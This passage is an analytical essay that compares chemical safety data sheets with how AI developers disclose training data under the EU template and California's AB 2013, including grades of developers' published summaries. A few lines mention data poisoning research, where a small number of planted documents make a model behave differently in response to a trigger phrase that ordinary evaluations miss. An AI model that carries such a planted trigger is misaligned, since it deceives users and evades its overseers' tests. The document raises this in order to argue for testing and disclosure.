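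Developers would also need to test the finished model, just as chemical makers must use test results for a whole mixture when they have them. Such tests can reveal leaked personal data, dangerous knowledge and many kinds of bias, even if these are missing from the labels. They are less useful for detecting planted text, because Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase.

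## What a sheet must list, for a chemical and for a dataset

After classifying a chemical mixture, a supplier lists the ingredients responsible for that classification in section 3 of the safety data sheet. OSHA requires each ingredient's chemical name, concentration and unique identifier, normally its Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) number.

The supplier must give the concentration as an exact percentage, but may give a range if the figure is a trade secret, the product varies from batch to batch, or one sheet covers several very similar mixtures. A supplier who keeps a name or percentage secret must say so on the sheet. If an untested mixture contains 1% or more of an ingredient whose acute toxicity is unknown, section 2 must state how much of the mixture consists of such ingredients.

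AI developers now have two binding disclosure lists, one European and one Californian, and a choice of voluntary forms. All of them are less specific about ingredients than section 3 of a chemical safety data sheet, partly because data has no equivalent of the CAS number, which identifies a chemical substance.

### What a CAS number does

The Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, indexes chemistry research and assigns a number to each substance it records. The digits carry no chemical meaning. Acetone's number is 67-64-1 whether the supplier calls it acetone, propanone or dimethyl ketone. The last digit is there to catch typing errors. It must match the final digit of the sum found by multiplying the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on. For acetone the sum is 4×1 + 6×2 + 7×3 + 6×4 = 61, so the last digit is 1.

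A shared number makes a short list useful because it links the sheet to what others have found out about the ingredient. The supplier must give exposure limits in section 8 for each ingredient listed in section 3, and must state in section 11 whether the chemical is on the main official lists of carcinogens. A doctor can use the number to search a database in another country and find studies that call the chemical by a different name. Daniel Teitelbaum's patients, some of whom knew only a trade name, had no such number to look up.

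Nobody assigns numbers like these to training data, but several existing identifiers could partly serve the same purpose. Domain names, such as example.com, are the easiest to collect, and website owners recognise their own. But a domain name doesn't identify the text on a site, which changes from year to year, and a single blogging platform may host millions of writers.

Common Crawl labels each of its crawls (for example, CC-MAIN-2024-10) and keeps the files online, so a crawl label and a page address together identify one fixed copy of a page. But crawl labels alone don't identify the text used for training, because developers discard so much of each crawl. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept just over 1% of the raw text from the 41 crawls it used.

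A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files produce the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Hashes therefore work very well for confirming that a file is the one a document describes, but poorly for recognising a work. A novelist who hashed her own manuscript would probably find no match in a developer's list, even if the model had trained on a differently formatted copy of the whole book. CAS numbers depend much less on the form in which a substance is supplied, so acetone has the same number in a drum and in a bottle of nail-varnish remover.

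A dataset's name and version are the closest equivalent to a CAS number, because researchers publish their findings under that name. Anyone who learns that a model was trained on C4 or LAION-5B can look up the research on duplicates in the first or the reports of illegal images in the second. The version matters as much as the name. LAION released a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, so "LAION-5B" alone does not establish which edition a developer used.

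Books have the best identifiers of any large category of text. When Anthropic settled a class action over pirated books, the class covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and a timely US copyright registration, which made a searchable list of titles possible. Most of the web has no similar identifiers. A developer who wanted to come close to the standard for chemicals would probably have to list a name and version for each packaged dataset, crawl labels and filtering code for web text, and hashes so that an inspector could confirm the files.

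### The voluntary forms

The best-known voluntary form for datasets is modelled on electronics datasheets rather than chemical safety sheets. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues noted that even the simplest electronic component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and proposed the same for datasets. Their published version has more than 50 questions in seven groups, covering a dataset's motivation, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

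Several of the questions resemble hazard statements and handling instructions. The maker states whether the data includes anything offensive, whether it could identify individuals, which tasks it is unsuitable for, and what a user could do to reduce any harms. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped that answering the questions would make people think about their choices while building the dataset.

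The idea spread unevenly. By 2021, Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets internally, according to Gebru and colleagues. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote one for the Pile, a large text corpus behind many early open language models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, encourages a shorter version called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with about 8% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about bias would go, had the least text. Only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a card of their own, according to an earlier analysis cited by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz in *Quality Assessment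 of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, modeled on the panel on food packets, in the same year as datasheets. The first version listed basic facts about a dataset and statistics calculated from it, such as the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. The second version focused on intended uses and matched them with alerts about known problems, which made it more like a chemical label. The project has stayed small, and statistics on variables suit a table of patients better than billions of web pages.

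In 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, description, creator and licence, the location and hash of each data file, and how records are laid out inside the files. An optional extension has fields for collection methods, known biases and personal information. Hugging Face and Kaggle, another data-sharing site, generate the files automatically, so hundreds of thousands of datasets have one. Croissant is used far more widely than datasheets ever were, but that is because it spares people the effort that Gebru and colleagues thought was the point of a datasheet. A program can compute a hash or count columns, but it can't work out whether the patients in a medical dataset agreed to share their records.

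The Data Provenance Standards are for companies that trade data with each other. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large businesses that includes IBM and Walmart, published the first full version in 2024. A supplier records who issued the dataset, which earlier datasets it derives from, and where, when and how it was generated. Other fields cover the licence, the consent records, the intended use and the countries where a buyer may or may not process the data. The last of these is a handling instruction, although it protects legal rights more than safety.

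The newest form is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out templates for datasets and models that NIST plans to pass on to the international standards bodies. Using them would be voluntary. The basic dataset template has seven fields, but the only compulsory one is for enough information to identify the dataset.

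A fuller version, the default profile, also requires composition and provenance, but most of the details under that heading are recommended or optional. The maker should describe its data sources, and may do so in general terms if there are too many to list. The dataset's size and a signed list of file hashes are optional. A version number and release date are compulsory if outsiders can obtain the dataset.

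The NIST profile covers hazards more fully than either of the binding laws. The maker must describe any personal data that it knows is in the dataset. It must also publish a risk analysis if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this dataset or a similar one. The analysis should cover illegal material and any remaining risks. If people read "similar" broadly, the LAION-5B findings might trigger this duty for most web-scraped image datasets. OSHA's rule is stricter about timing, because a chemical maker must review the evidence even if nobody has yet reported an injury.

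An optional field lets the maker list uses of the dataset, or combinations with other data, that it knows to be unwise. Of all the fields in the forms, this is the closest to the "incompatible materials" line on a chemical sheet, the kind of information that mattered at the Napp plant. For example, two datasets that are harmless separately might reveal the identities of the people in them when combined.

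### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. It covers open-source models and every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not cover documents that a finished model only retrieves while answering a question.

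The company must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, much as a safety data sheet accompanies the goods. A company that modifies another firm's model describes only the data it added and links to the original summary.

The first part of the template identifies the company, the model and any earlier model on which it is based. The company then ticks a size band for each type of data, measured after cleaning and before training:

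| Type of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are so wide that a text corpus could grow ten-thousandfold and stay in the middle one. The company also describes the kinds of content, the languages and, where practicable, other characteristics such as the regions or groups of people the data represents. It gives the month it last collected data. The summary does not show exactly how much each source contributed, a detail the Commission deliberately left out.

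The second part covers sources, starting with datasets that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free, including Common Crawl's. The company must name and link to each "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. It cannot split a dataset to get under the threshold. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the same total, so the list for each type of data can have no more than 33 entries. Smaller public datasets need only a general description.

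English Wikipedia was tiny next to Common Crawl in GPT-3's training corpus and would have fallen far below the threshold of 3% of the public datasets. OpenAI would not have had to name it, even though the company gave it extra weight in training.

The company can give less detail about private data. For archives licensed from rightsholders, it answers yes or no and ticks the type of data, without having to name the licensor. For other private datasets, it names the main ones if they are publicly known and gives a general description if not.

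The longest set of fields concerns pages that the company scraped itself or had scraped on its behalf. The company must name its crawlers and explain their purpose and behaviour, including whether they respected robots.txt, paywalls and captchas. It also gives the months in which collection began and ended, describes the types of website and content, and lists the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

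Suppose a large company and a small one each scrape 5 million domains. The large company must list 500,000 of them, but the small one only 1,000, or 0.02%, because its list is capped at 1,000 once it has scraped more than 20,000 domains. The large company's list would probably account for most of the text it scraped, because a few websites are far bigger than the rest. But the list would not show which pages remained after filtering, since domains are ranked by what the company scraped, and a filter may discard most of a big site.

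A company that relies on Common Crawl can avoid the domain list, because the template counts Common Crawl as a public dataset and requires only a link to it. A company that crawls the same pages itself must publish the domains. Anyone can look up which sites are in a Common Crawl release, but not which of them the developer kept. For domains outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used a site.

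Three kinds of source remain. For user data, the company states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services in general terms. For synthetic data, it names any model on the market that generated the text and gives some information about any unreleased ones, including its own. Everything else goes under "other sources", which would include the example answers OpenAI's contractors wrote for its early assistant.

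The synthetic-data field names the source model, so a later developer could test that model for bad traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggested. The field doesn't require developers to state what share of the corpus is synthetic, though the NIST profile recommends it.

In the last part, the company describes how it honoured opt-outs, the notices rightsholders use under EU copyright law to exclude their work from data mining. It also describes in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material, which it might do with keyword lists or classifiers. It does not have to report how much illegal content it found or how much its filters probably missed.

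### California's twelve items

AB 2013 has no official form. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post documentation that includes a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, with these twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers, with estimates for datasets that keep changing.
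4. The types of data points, meaning the labels used or, for unlabelled data, the general characteristics.
5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which is data about groups of consumers with individual identities removed.
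9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or changed the data, and for what purpose.
10. When somebody collected the data, and whether collection is continuing.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data. An explanation of why is optional.

The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, and a developer must post documentation again before any substantial change to a system. "Training" includes testing, validation and fine-tuning. California's *Civil Code section 3111* exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

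AB 2013 has no numerical thresholds and leaves its main terms undefined. A data point could be a token, a page or a whole book, so two developers with identical corpora could correctly report numbers that differ by a factor of thousands. The law doesn't define "dataset" either. The law firm Goodwin (2025) takes "data" and "datasets" to cover any item used in training, including creative works, because the law treats data as something copyright can protect, and US copyright does not protect bare facts.

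Half of the items begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with a yes or no. That can be informative for a small dataset, but for a web-scraped corpus the answers on copyright and personal information will almost always be yes, and the same for every developer that trains on the web. Readers would learn about as little from these answers as customers would from a chemical supplier who wrote only "contains hazardous ingredients".

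### What the AI lists leave out

| | Safety data sheet | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for listing an ingredient | Health hazard, usually above a cut-off value | Size: over 3% of public datasets, top 10% of scraped domains | None; one summary covers all datasets |
| Names | Each hazardous ingredient | Large public datasets, top domains, some private datasets | Sources or owners |
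| Unique identifier | CAS number or equivalent | Link to each large public dataset, if there is one | None |
| Amount | Exact percentage, with exceptions | Three size bands for each main type of data | Number of data points, in ranges |
| Dates | Preparation or last revision of the sheet | Last update of the summary, latest data collection, crawling period | Collection period, first use |
| Treatment of the material | No separate section | Opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed data, and why |
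| Hazard class and warnings | Section 2 | None | None, but personal information needs a yes or no |
| Safe handling and protection | Sections 7 and 8 | None | None |
| Response to an accident | Sections 4 to 6 | None | None |
| Evidence about harm | Section 11 | None | None |
| Admission of gaps | Unknown acute toxicity; subheadings with no information | "Not known" for some dates; reasons for gaps in older models' summaries | No rule |

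A sheet for acetone carries standard warnings that the liquid and its vapour are highly flammable and that it irritates the eyes, and instructions to keep it away from heat and sparks. Neither AI law requires anything comparable, so a developer could publish a complete EU summary without any warnings or instructions. A warning on a corpus might read: "Contains names and phone numbers that a model may repeat. Remove duplicate pages before training." Another might identify sources that anyone can edit, with an instruction to test the model for planted behaviour.

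The two approaches also use different tests for what to list. A chemical supplier must list even a small amount of a carcinogen but can leave out water, however much there is. The European template selects mainly by size, so it gives a large, harmless encyclopaedia its own line but not a minor site with leaked medical records. The 250 planted documents that Souly and colleagues used would be far too few to affect either the 3% test or the domain ranking.

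Much of this follows from the template's purpose. The first aim the European Commission lists is to help people enforce their rights, above all copyright. A photographer wants to know whether a company used her pictures, even if they are harmless. The Commission also mentions businesses that build on a model, but its example is businesses checking the data's diversity to guard against discrimination. The languages and regions in the first part of the template would help somewhat with that.

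Other parts of the AI Act also deal with hazards. Companies must keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they looked for unsuitable sources and detectable biases, and makers of the most advanced models must assess wider risks. So a company may well have already written some of what a hazard section would contain. But the hospital software firm that builds on its model cannot read that documentation, whereas an employer who buys a solvent gets the whole chemical sheet. The voluntary forms show that questions about hazards are not especially hard to ask. Gebru and colleagues included unsuitable uses and possible harms in 2018, seven years before the Commission finished its template.

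### Proposals to list every work

Rightsholders have made the opposite objection, that the summaries list too little. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution stating that developers should provide an itemised list of every copyright-protected item used in training (European Parliament, 2026). The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution is not binding, and the call for an itemised list appears in its preamble. The numbered requests in the committee text behind the resolution, *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), include an improved template and a legal presumption that a developer used protected works if it fails to meet the transparency duties.

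In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission repeated what the template already contains and promised only to explore whether rightsholders need further ways to get information.

An itemised list of the copyrighted works in a training corpus would come close to an index of the entire corpus, because copyright in Europe is automatic and covers almost every recent blog post, review and photograph on the web. Most entries would have no ISBN or other number that authors could use to find their work.

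A US bill avoids part of this problem by covering only works registered with the Copyright Office. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, in February 2026. Developers would have to send the office a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each such work at least 30 days before releasing a model or using it commercially, and the office would put the notices in a public database. Registration would act as a kind of cut-off value, and registered works already have identifying numbers. Courts could impose at least $5,000 for each failure to file, up to $2.5 million a year. If each missing work counted as a separate failure, a developer would reach the annual limit after at most 500 omissions, and further omissions that year would not increase the penalty.

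The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (TRAIN Act, 2025) would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. Mondaq reports that two members of the House introduced a matching bill in January 2026. The developer would have to hand over copies of the material or records that identify it with certainty. This is much more precise than a domain name, but the developer would give the information only to the copyright owner who requested it and would not have to publish a list.

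Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, reviewed 40 laws, rulings and policy documents and found none that creates a general duty to credit authors when their work is used in training. He notes that both US bills give rights to copyright owners, who are often publishers rather than writers. To request a subpoena under the TRAIN Act, an owner would also need a good-faith belief that a developer had used the work, which may be hard to form without some published information. In a British survey that Kochetkov cites, 22% of artists reported that AI developers had trained on their work, and 63% did not know whether they had.

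## What AI developers have disclosed so far

The EU's requirement that AI developers summarise their training data took effect on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce it until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its powers. Older models are exempt until August 2027.

The office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order corrections. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for answering the office's questions inaccurately. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*,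 a web page that tracks and grades the summaries, cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the office is already investigating whether developers have complied.

### From five summaries to eighty

At first, the large developers each published one paragraph about their training data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an article by the European digital policy group Open Future, reproduces three of these paragraphs. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU disclosure duty began and described its training data as public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google and Mistral wrote slightly more about Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. All three had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which committed them to publishing the full summary.

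In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for public summaries of training data using search engines and chatbots, then manually checked model repositories, legal pages and technical papers. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also found a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a public summary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had apparently published none. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required.

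The count rose quickly as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that includes two of the study's three authors, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start issuing fines, although the company had released the model the previous December. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the rush. Some of the later growth has other causes, such as new models and a batch of summaries from Microsoft for older models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not due until 2027.

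The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none, up from 20 in August. Fourteen are Google's and six are Anthropic's. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. The count could be too high, because Google covers whole families of models with one document and some of its fourteen may depend on what counts as a separate model. It could also be too low, because the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot appear in neither list, although the lab named both in August when it complained that it could find only one Chinese developer's summary. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have published summaries since then.

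### How the grades work

Blankvoort and colleagues split the European template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. Evaluators score each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiply the score by a weight for the question's importance. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to reflect whether somebody with rights to protect could act on the document. Questions that don't apply to a model are left out, and the averages are converted to letter grades.

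These are some of the lab's grades as of early December:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
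| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then. Of those, 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness, including all six of OpenAI's and all eight of Anthropic's.

Phi-4's summary is the worst in the table. Its marks are low mainly because Microsoft left out whole sections. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft did not yet have to publish a summary for Phi-4, because the model came out in December 2024.

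The grades show fairly well how thoroughly a developer filled in the template, but they show less reliably how much a reader learns from it. In the original study, one evaluator scored the documents and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but that is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately. The evaluators also treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who volunteered more, so a C doesn't mean that a developer broke the law. Bria earned high marks partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

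Some of the section scores are also odd. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the section on private datasets 35% for transparency and 100% for usefulness. In that section, Anthropic wrote only that it obtains such datasets from third parties "covering diverse domains and content types". Comprehension was the only part of usefulness that applied, so the sentence presumably got full marks because it is easy to understand. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives one of OpenAI's models the same two scores for that section. The correctness score also can't be a check against the training corpus, because the evaluators have never seen it.

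### What the largest developers left vague

The developers' own documents support most of AI Accountability Lab's complaints. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl but not which crawl they used. Naming the crawl would take a few characters and would let a website owner look up which of her pages the developer could have had. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has only one sentence on large public datasets, which says that the data includes text from Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, adds unnamed "specialized datasets" from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), doesn't name any public dataset.

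Developers fall further short of the template when disclosing websites. It requires large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, but in August the lab found that no developer had named the sites it crawled. OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. Anthropic does the same and adds that "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net are included", which covers well over 100 million registered names. SpacexAI mentions the social network X, but only as part of what its main domains "may comprise".

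Words like "may" and "some" make other answers hard to use. OpenAI gives its latest collection date as "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which, read literally, sets no limit on the rest. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the hashes of known illegal ones. The lab found similar wording from Microsoft and objects that somebody harmed by the data can't tell whether the company took the step for that model or only takes it sometimes.

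The lab also criticised xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material, which is a serious omission for an image model's developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention such material by name in these two summaries either. On illegal content, Anthropic says only that it uses measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

Some of the text in these documents would fit almost any large model, so it doesn't help a reader tell GPT-6 Astra from Grok. OpenAI and SpacexAI both describe their data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", and the rest of the sentence is also the same in both documents. They also share most of a passage on why they use synthetic data.

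It is often unclear which models a document covers. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could not find one for the related models Sol and Terra. The second version of SpacexAI's summary has Grok 4.5 in the title but lists the model as Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned successor. Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model, and the lab notes that these often reveal important differences between related models.

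The summaries can be hard to find. The AI Act requires developers to publish them alongside the model, but the lab reached OpenAI's through a general help page on the Act and found several other companies' pages more or less by accident. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, propose that the AI Office host every summary on one portal, with an online form to guide developers through the fields. That would also make it much easier to identify missing summaries.

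The summaries contain some new information. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders know which models to test for bad traits. Anthropic names only types of model, such as "large language models", but it discloses that it may train on its employees' use of unreleased models. It also says that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts", which is apparently the summary's only mention of the books Anthropic bought and scanned.

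### OpenAI's answers to Europe and California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026), the law contains no penalties or enforcement procedure of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that a legislative committee, in its analysis, expected the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 260 words long and covers all the company's public systems. Set beside the European summary for GPT-6 Astra, it looks like this:

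| Subject | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Named datasets | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawler | GPTBot, with a description of how it behaves | Not mentioned |
| Websites | Kinds of site | Not mentioned |
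| Collection period | Crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026 | From about 2018, continuing |
| First use | Not asked | 2021 |
| Data from other companies | Partnerships that may include archives and metadata; other private datasets | Data "that we partner with third parties to access" |
| Copyright | Respects robots.txt; uses a US government list of piracy sites when deciding what to exclude | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
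| User data | May use conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Information from users, who can opt out |
| Personal information | Filters to reduce it | May be present; "steps" to reduce it |
| Synthetic data | Three named models, plus unnamed specialised ones | Used, with no models named |

Part of the difference comes from scope, since a text about every system has to be more general than a text about one. But most of the extra detail appears where the European template has a narrow field, such as the name of the crawler or of the model that generated synthetic text. California asks for "sources or owners", and OpenAI replied with categories. The same company seems to disclose more when a form has specific fields, though the missing domain names show that a specific field is not always enough.

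OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its European summary it gives 2013 as the start of crawling, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may cover pages that someone else crawled and passed on. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the two documents contradict each other or use "collect" in different senses. AB 2013 covers only systems released since 2022, which may explain why OpenAI gives 2021 as the date of first use even though it had trained GPT-3 by 2020.

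### Other filings in California

Anthropic's California filing is longer and goes through the twelve items in order. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's and finds that neither company identifies a specific dataset. Anthropic explains more. For example, it says that it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler and that these pages contain personal information only "incidentally".

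Tyler Johnston is much more critical in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* A detection program classed the whole disclosure as machine-written, but this has little bearing on its accuracy. Johnston's more important objections are to the content. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston considered too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. In the European summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion (ten thousand billion) tokens of text, which supports Johnston's estimate.

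Anthropic told Californians that they could find the data collection period in the technical documents it publishes with each model. Johnston checked the document for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not find the period there. Johnston also could not find the dates when Anthropic first used the data. Anthropic says in its filing that the data may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that the sources contain it, which would be true of any dataset. According to Johnston, the filing also omits the scanned books, unless Anthropic counts them as data from commercial partners. Even so, Johnston thinks the filing may be the best from the leading companies.

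California has no central register either, so it is harder to establish who else complied on time, and two law firms gave different answers in the same month. Goodwin wrote on 16 January that it knew of no filings besides OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A week later, Davis+Gilbert wrote that Google had also published its documentation by 1 January. xAI, which was suing to overturn the law, has filed too, and Johnston describes its documentation as similarly vague.

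Smaller companies are taking the same approach. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, wrote its filing as questions and answers. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired?* says the company downloaded public datasets from websites that host training data for academic and industry teams, but it does not name the datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicts that the first filings will become the working standard because no one has told developers they need to provide more.

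### The case for the developers

The developers have a reasonable defence on several points. Both laws require only a summary, and the AI Act's explanation of the duty says it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". California's law lets developers give the number of data points in ranges and does not define "high-level". The Commission chose the wide European size bands. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises it for rejecting the group's proposal for precise figures, and Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* finds that the bands often group very different models together. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpacexAI all ticked the top band for text, which has no upper limit.

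A missing summary isn't always a breach. Developers have extra time for older models, and a developer that modifies a model has to describe only the data it added. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that OpenAI might not have to provide a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol is built on Luna, but the lab plans to treat such models as separate in future because of their size and capabilities.

Cost is a weak excuse for not disclosing training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can fill in the disclosure template, well-funded laboratories can too. That is right about the paperwork, but it overlooks the legal risk of naming sources, which is much lower for a company like Bria that has licensed everything it used than for one that scraped most of the web.

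The defence is weakest on domain names, because uncertainty about how many names to list hardly explains a list of website categories without any names. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* does report uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule, and the field's heading does ask for a "summary of the most relevant domain names".

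## How much may be kept secret

AI developers also defend short summaries by saying that the sources of their data are trade secrets. Chemical makers raised the same objection to the Hazard Communication Standard in the early 1980s. Unions wanted to study the dangers themselves, so they wanted suppliers to name every hazardous ingredient. Businesses that bought chemicals took a similar view. Companies that blended chemicals replied that their survival could depend on keeping an ingredient's identity secret. According to OSHA's account of the dispute in the Federal Register (1985), nearly everyone agreed that suppliers should disclose the hazards and the precautions. OSHA based its compromise on that agreement, so a supplier may withhold an ingredient's identity but must still disclose the hazards.

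### The chemical compromise

The current rule, as Oregon OSHA describes it, lets a supplier leave an ingredient's name, identifying number and exact concentration out of section 3 of the safety data sheet. The supplier must be able to support the claim of secrecy and must still disclose the ingredient's properties and effects. OSHA (2017) told one company that it could not leave the space for a secret blank, because the sheet has to show that something is missing.

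Suppliers used to be able to withhold a secret concentration altogether. Under the 2024 revision, they must give the narrowest range that fits from a list of 13, which run from 0.1–1% to 80–100%. An ingredient at exactly 12% fits both 7–13% and 10–30%, so the supplier must print 7–13%. Below 30%, a supplier may join two neighbouring ranges if the amount varies too much for one. An ingredient that varies between 4% and 9% would appear as 3–10%. No single range spans more than a factor of ten, so even the widest is far narrower than the size bands in the European AI template.

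In a medical emergency, the supplier must give the secret to the treating clinician immediately. The supplier may ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement once circumstances permit. A clinician who reveals the secret for any other purpose breaks the law in most states and may owe substantial damages, according to LSU Law Center's *Trade Secrets*.

When there is no emergency, toxicologists, industrial hygienists and other health professionals can ask for the withheld information, and so can workers and their representatives. They must apply in writing, describe the health need, explain why the rest of the sheet is not enough, and agree to keep the information secret. A supplier that refuses has 30 days to give its reasons and evidence in writing. The applicant can take the refusal to OSHA, which can demand to see the information. The rule never requires a supplier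 to reveal a secret manufacturing process.

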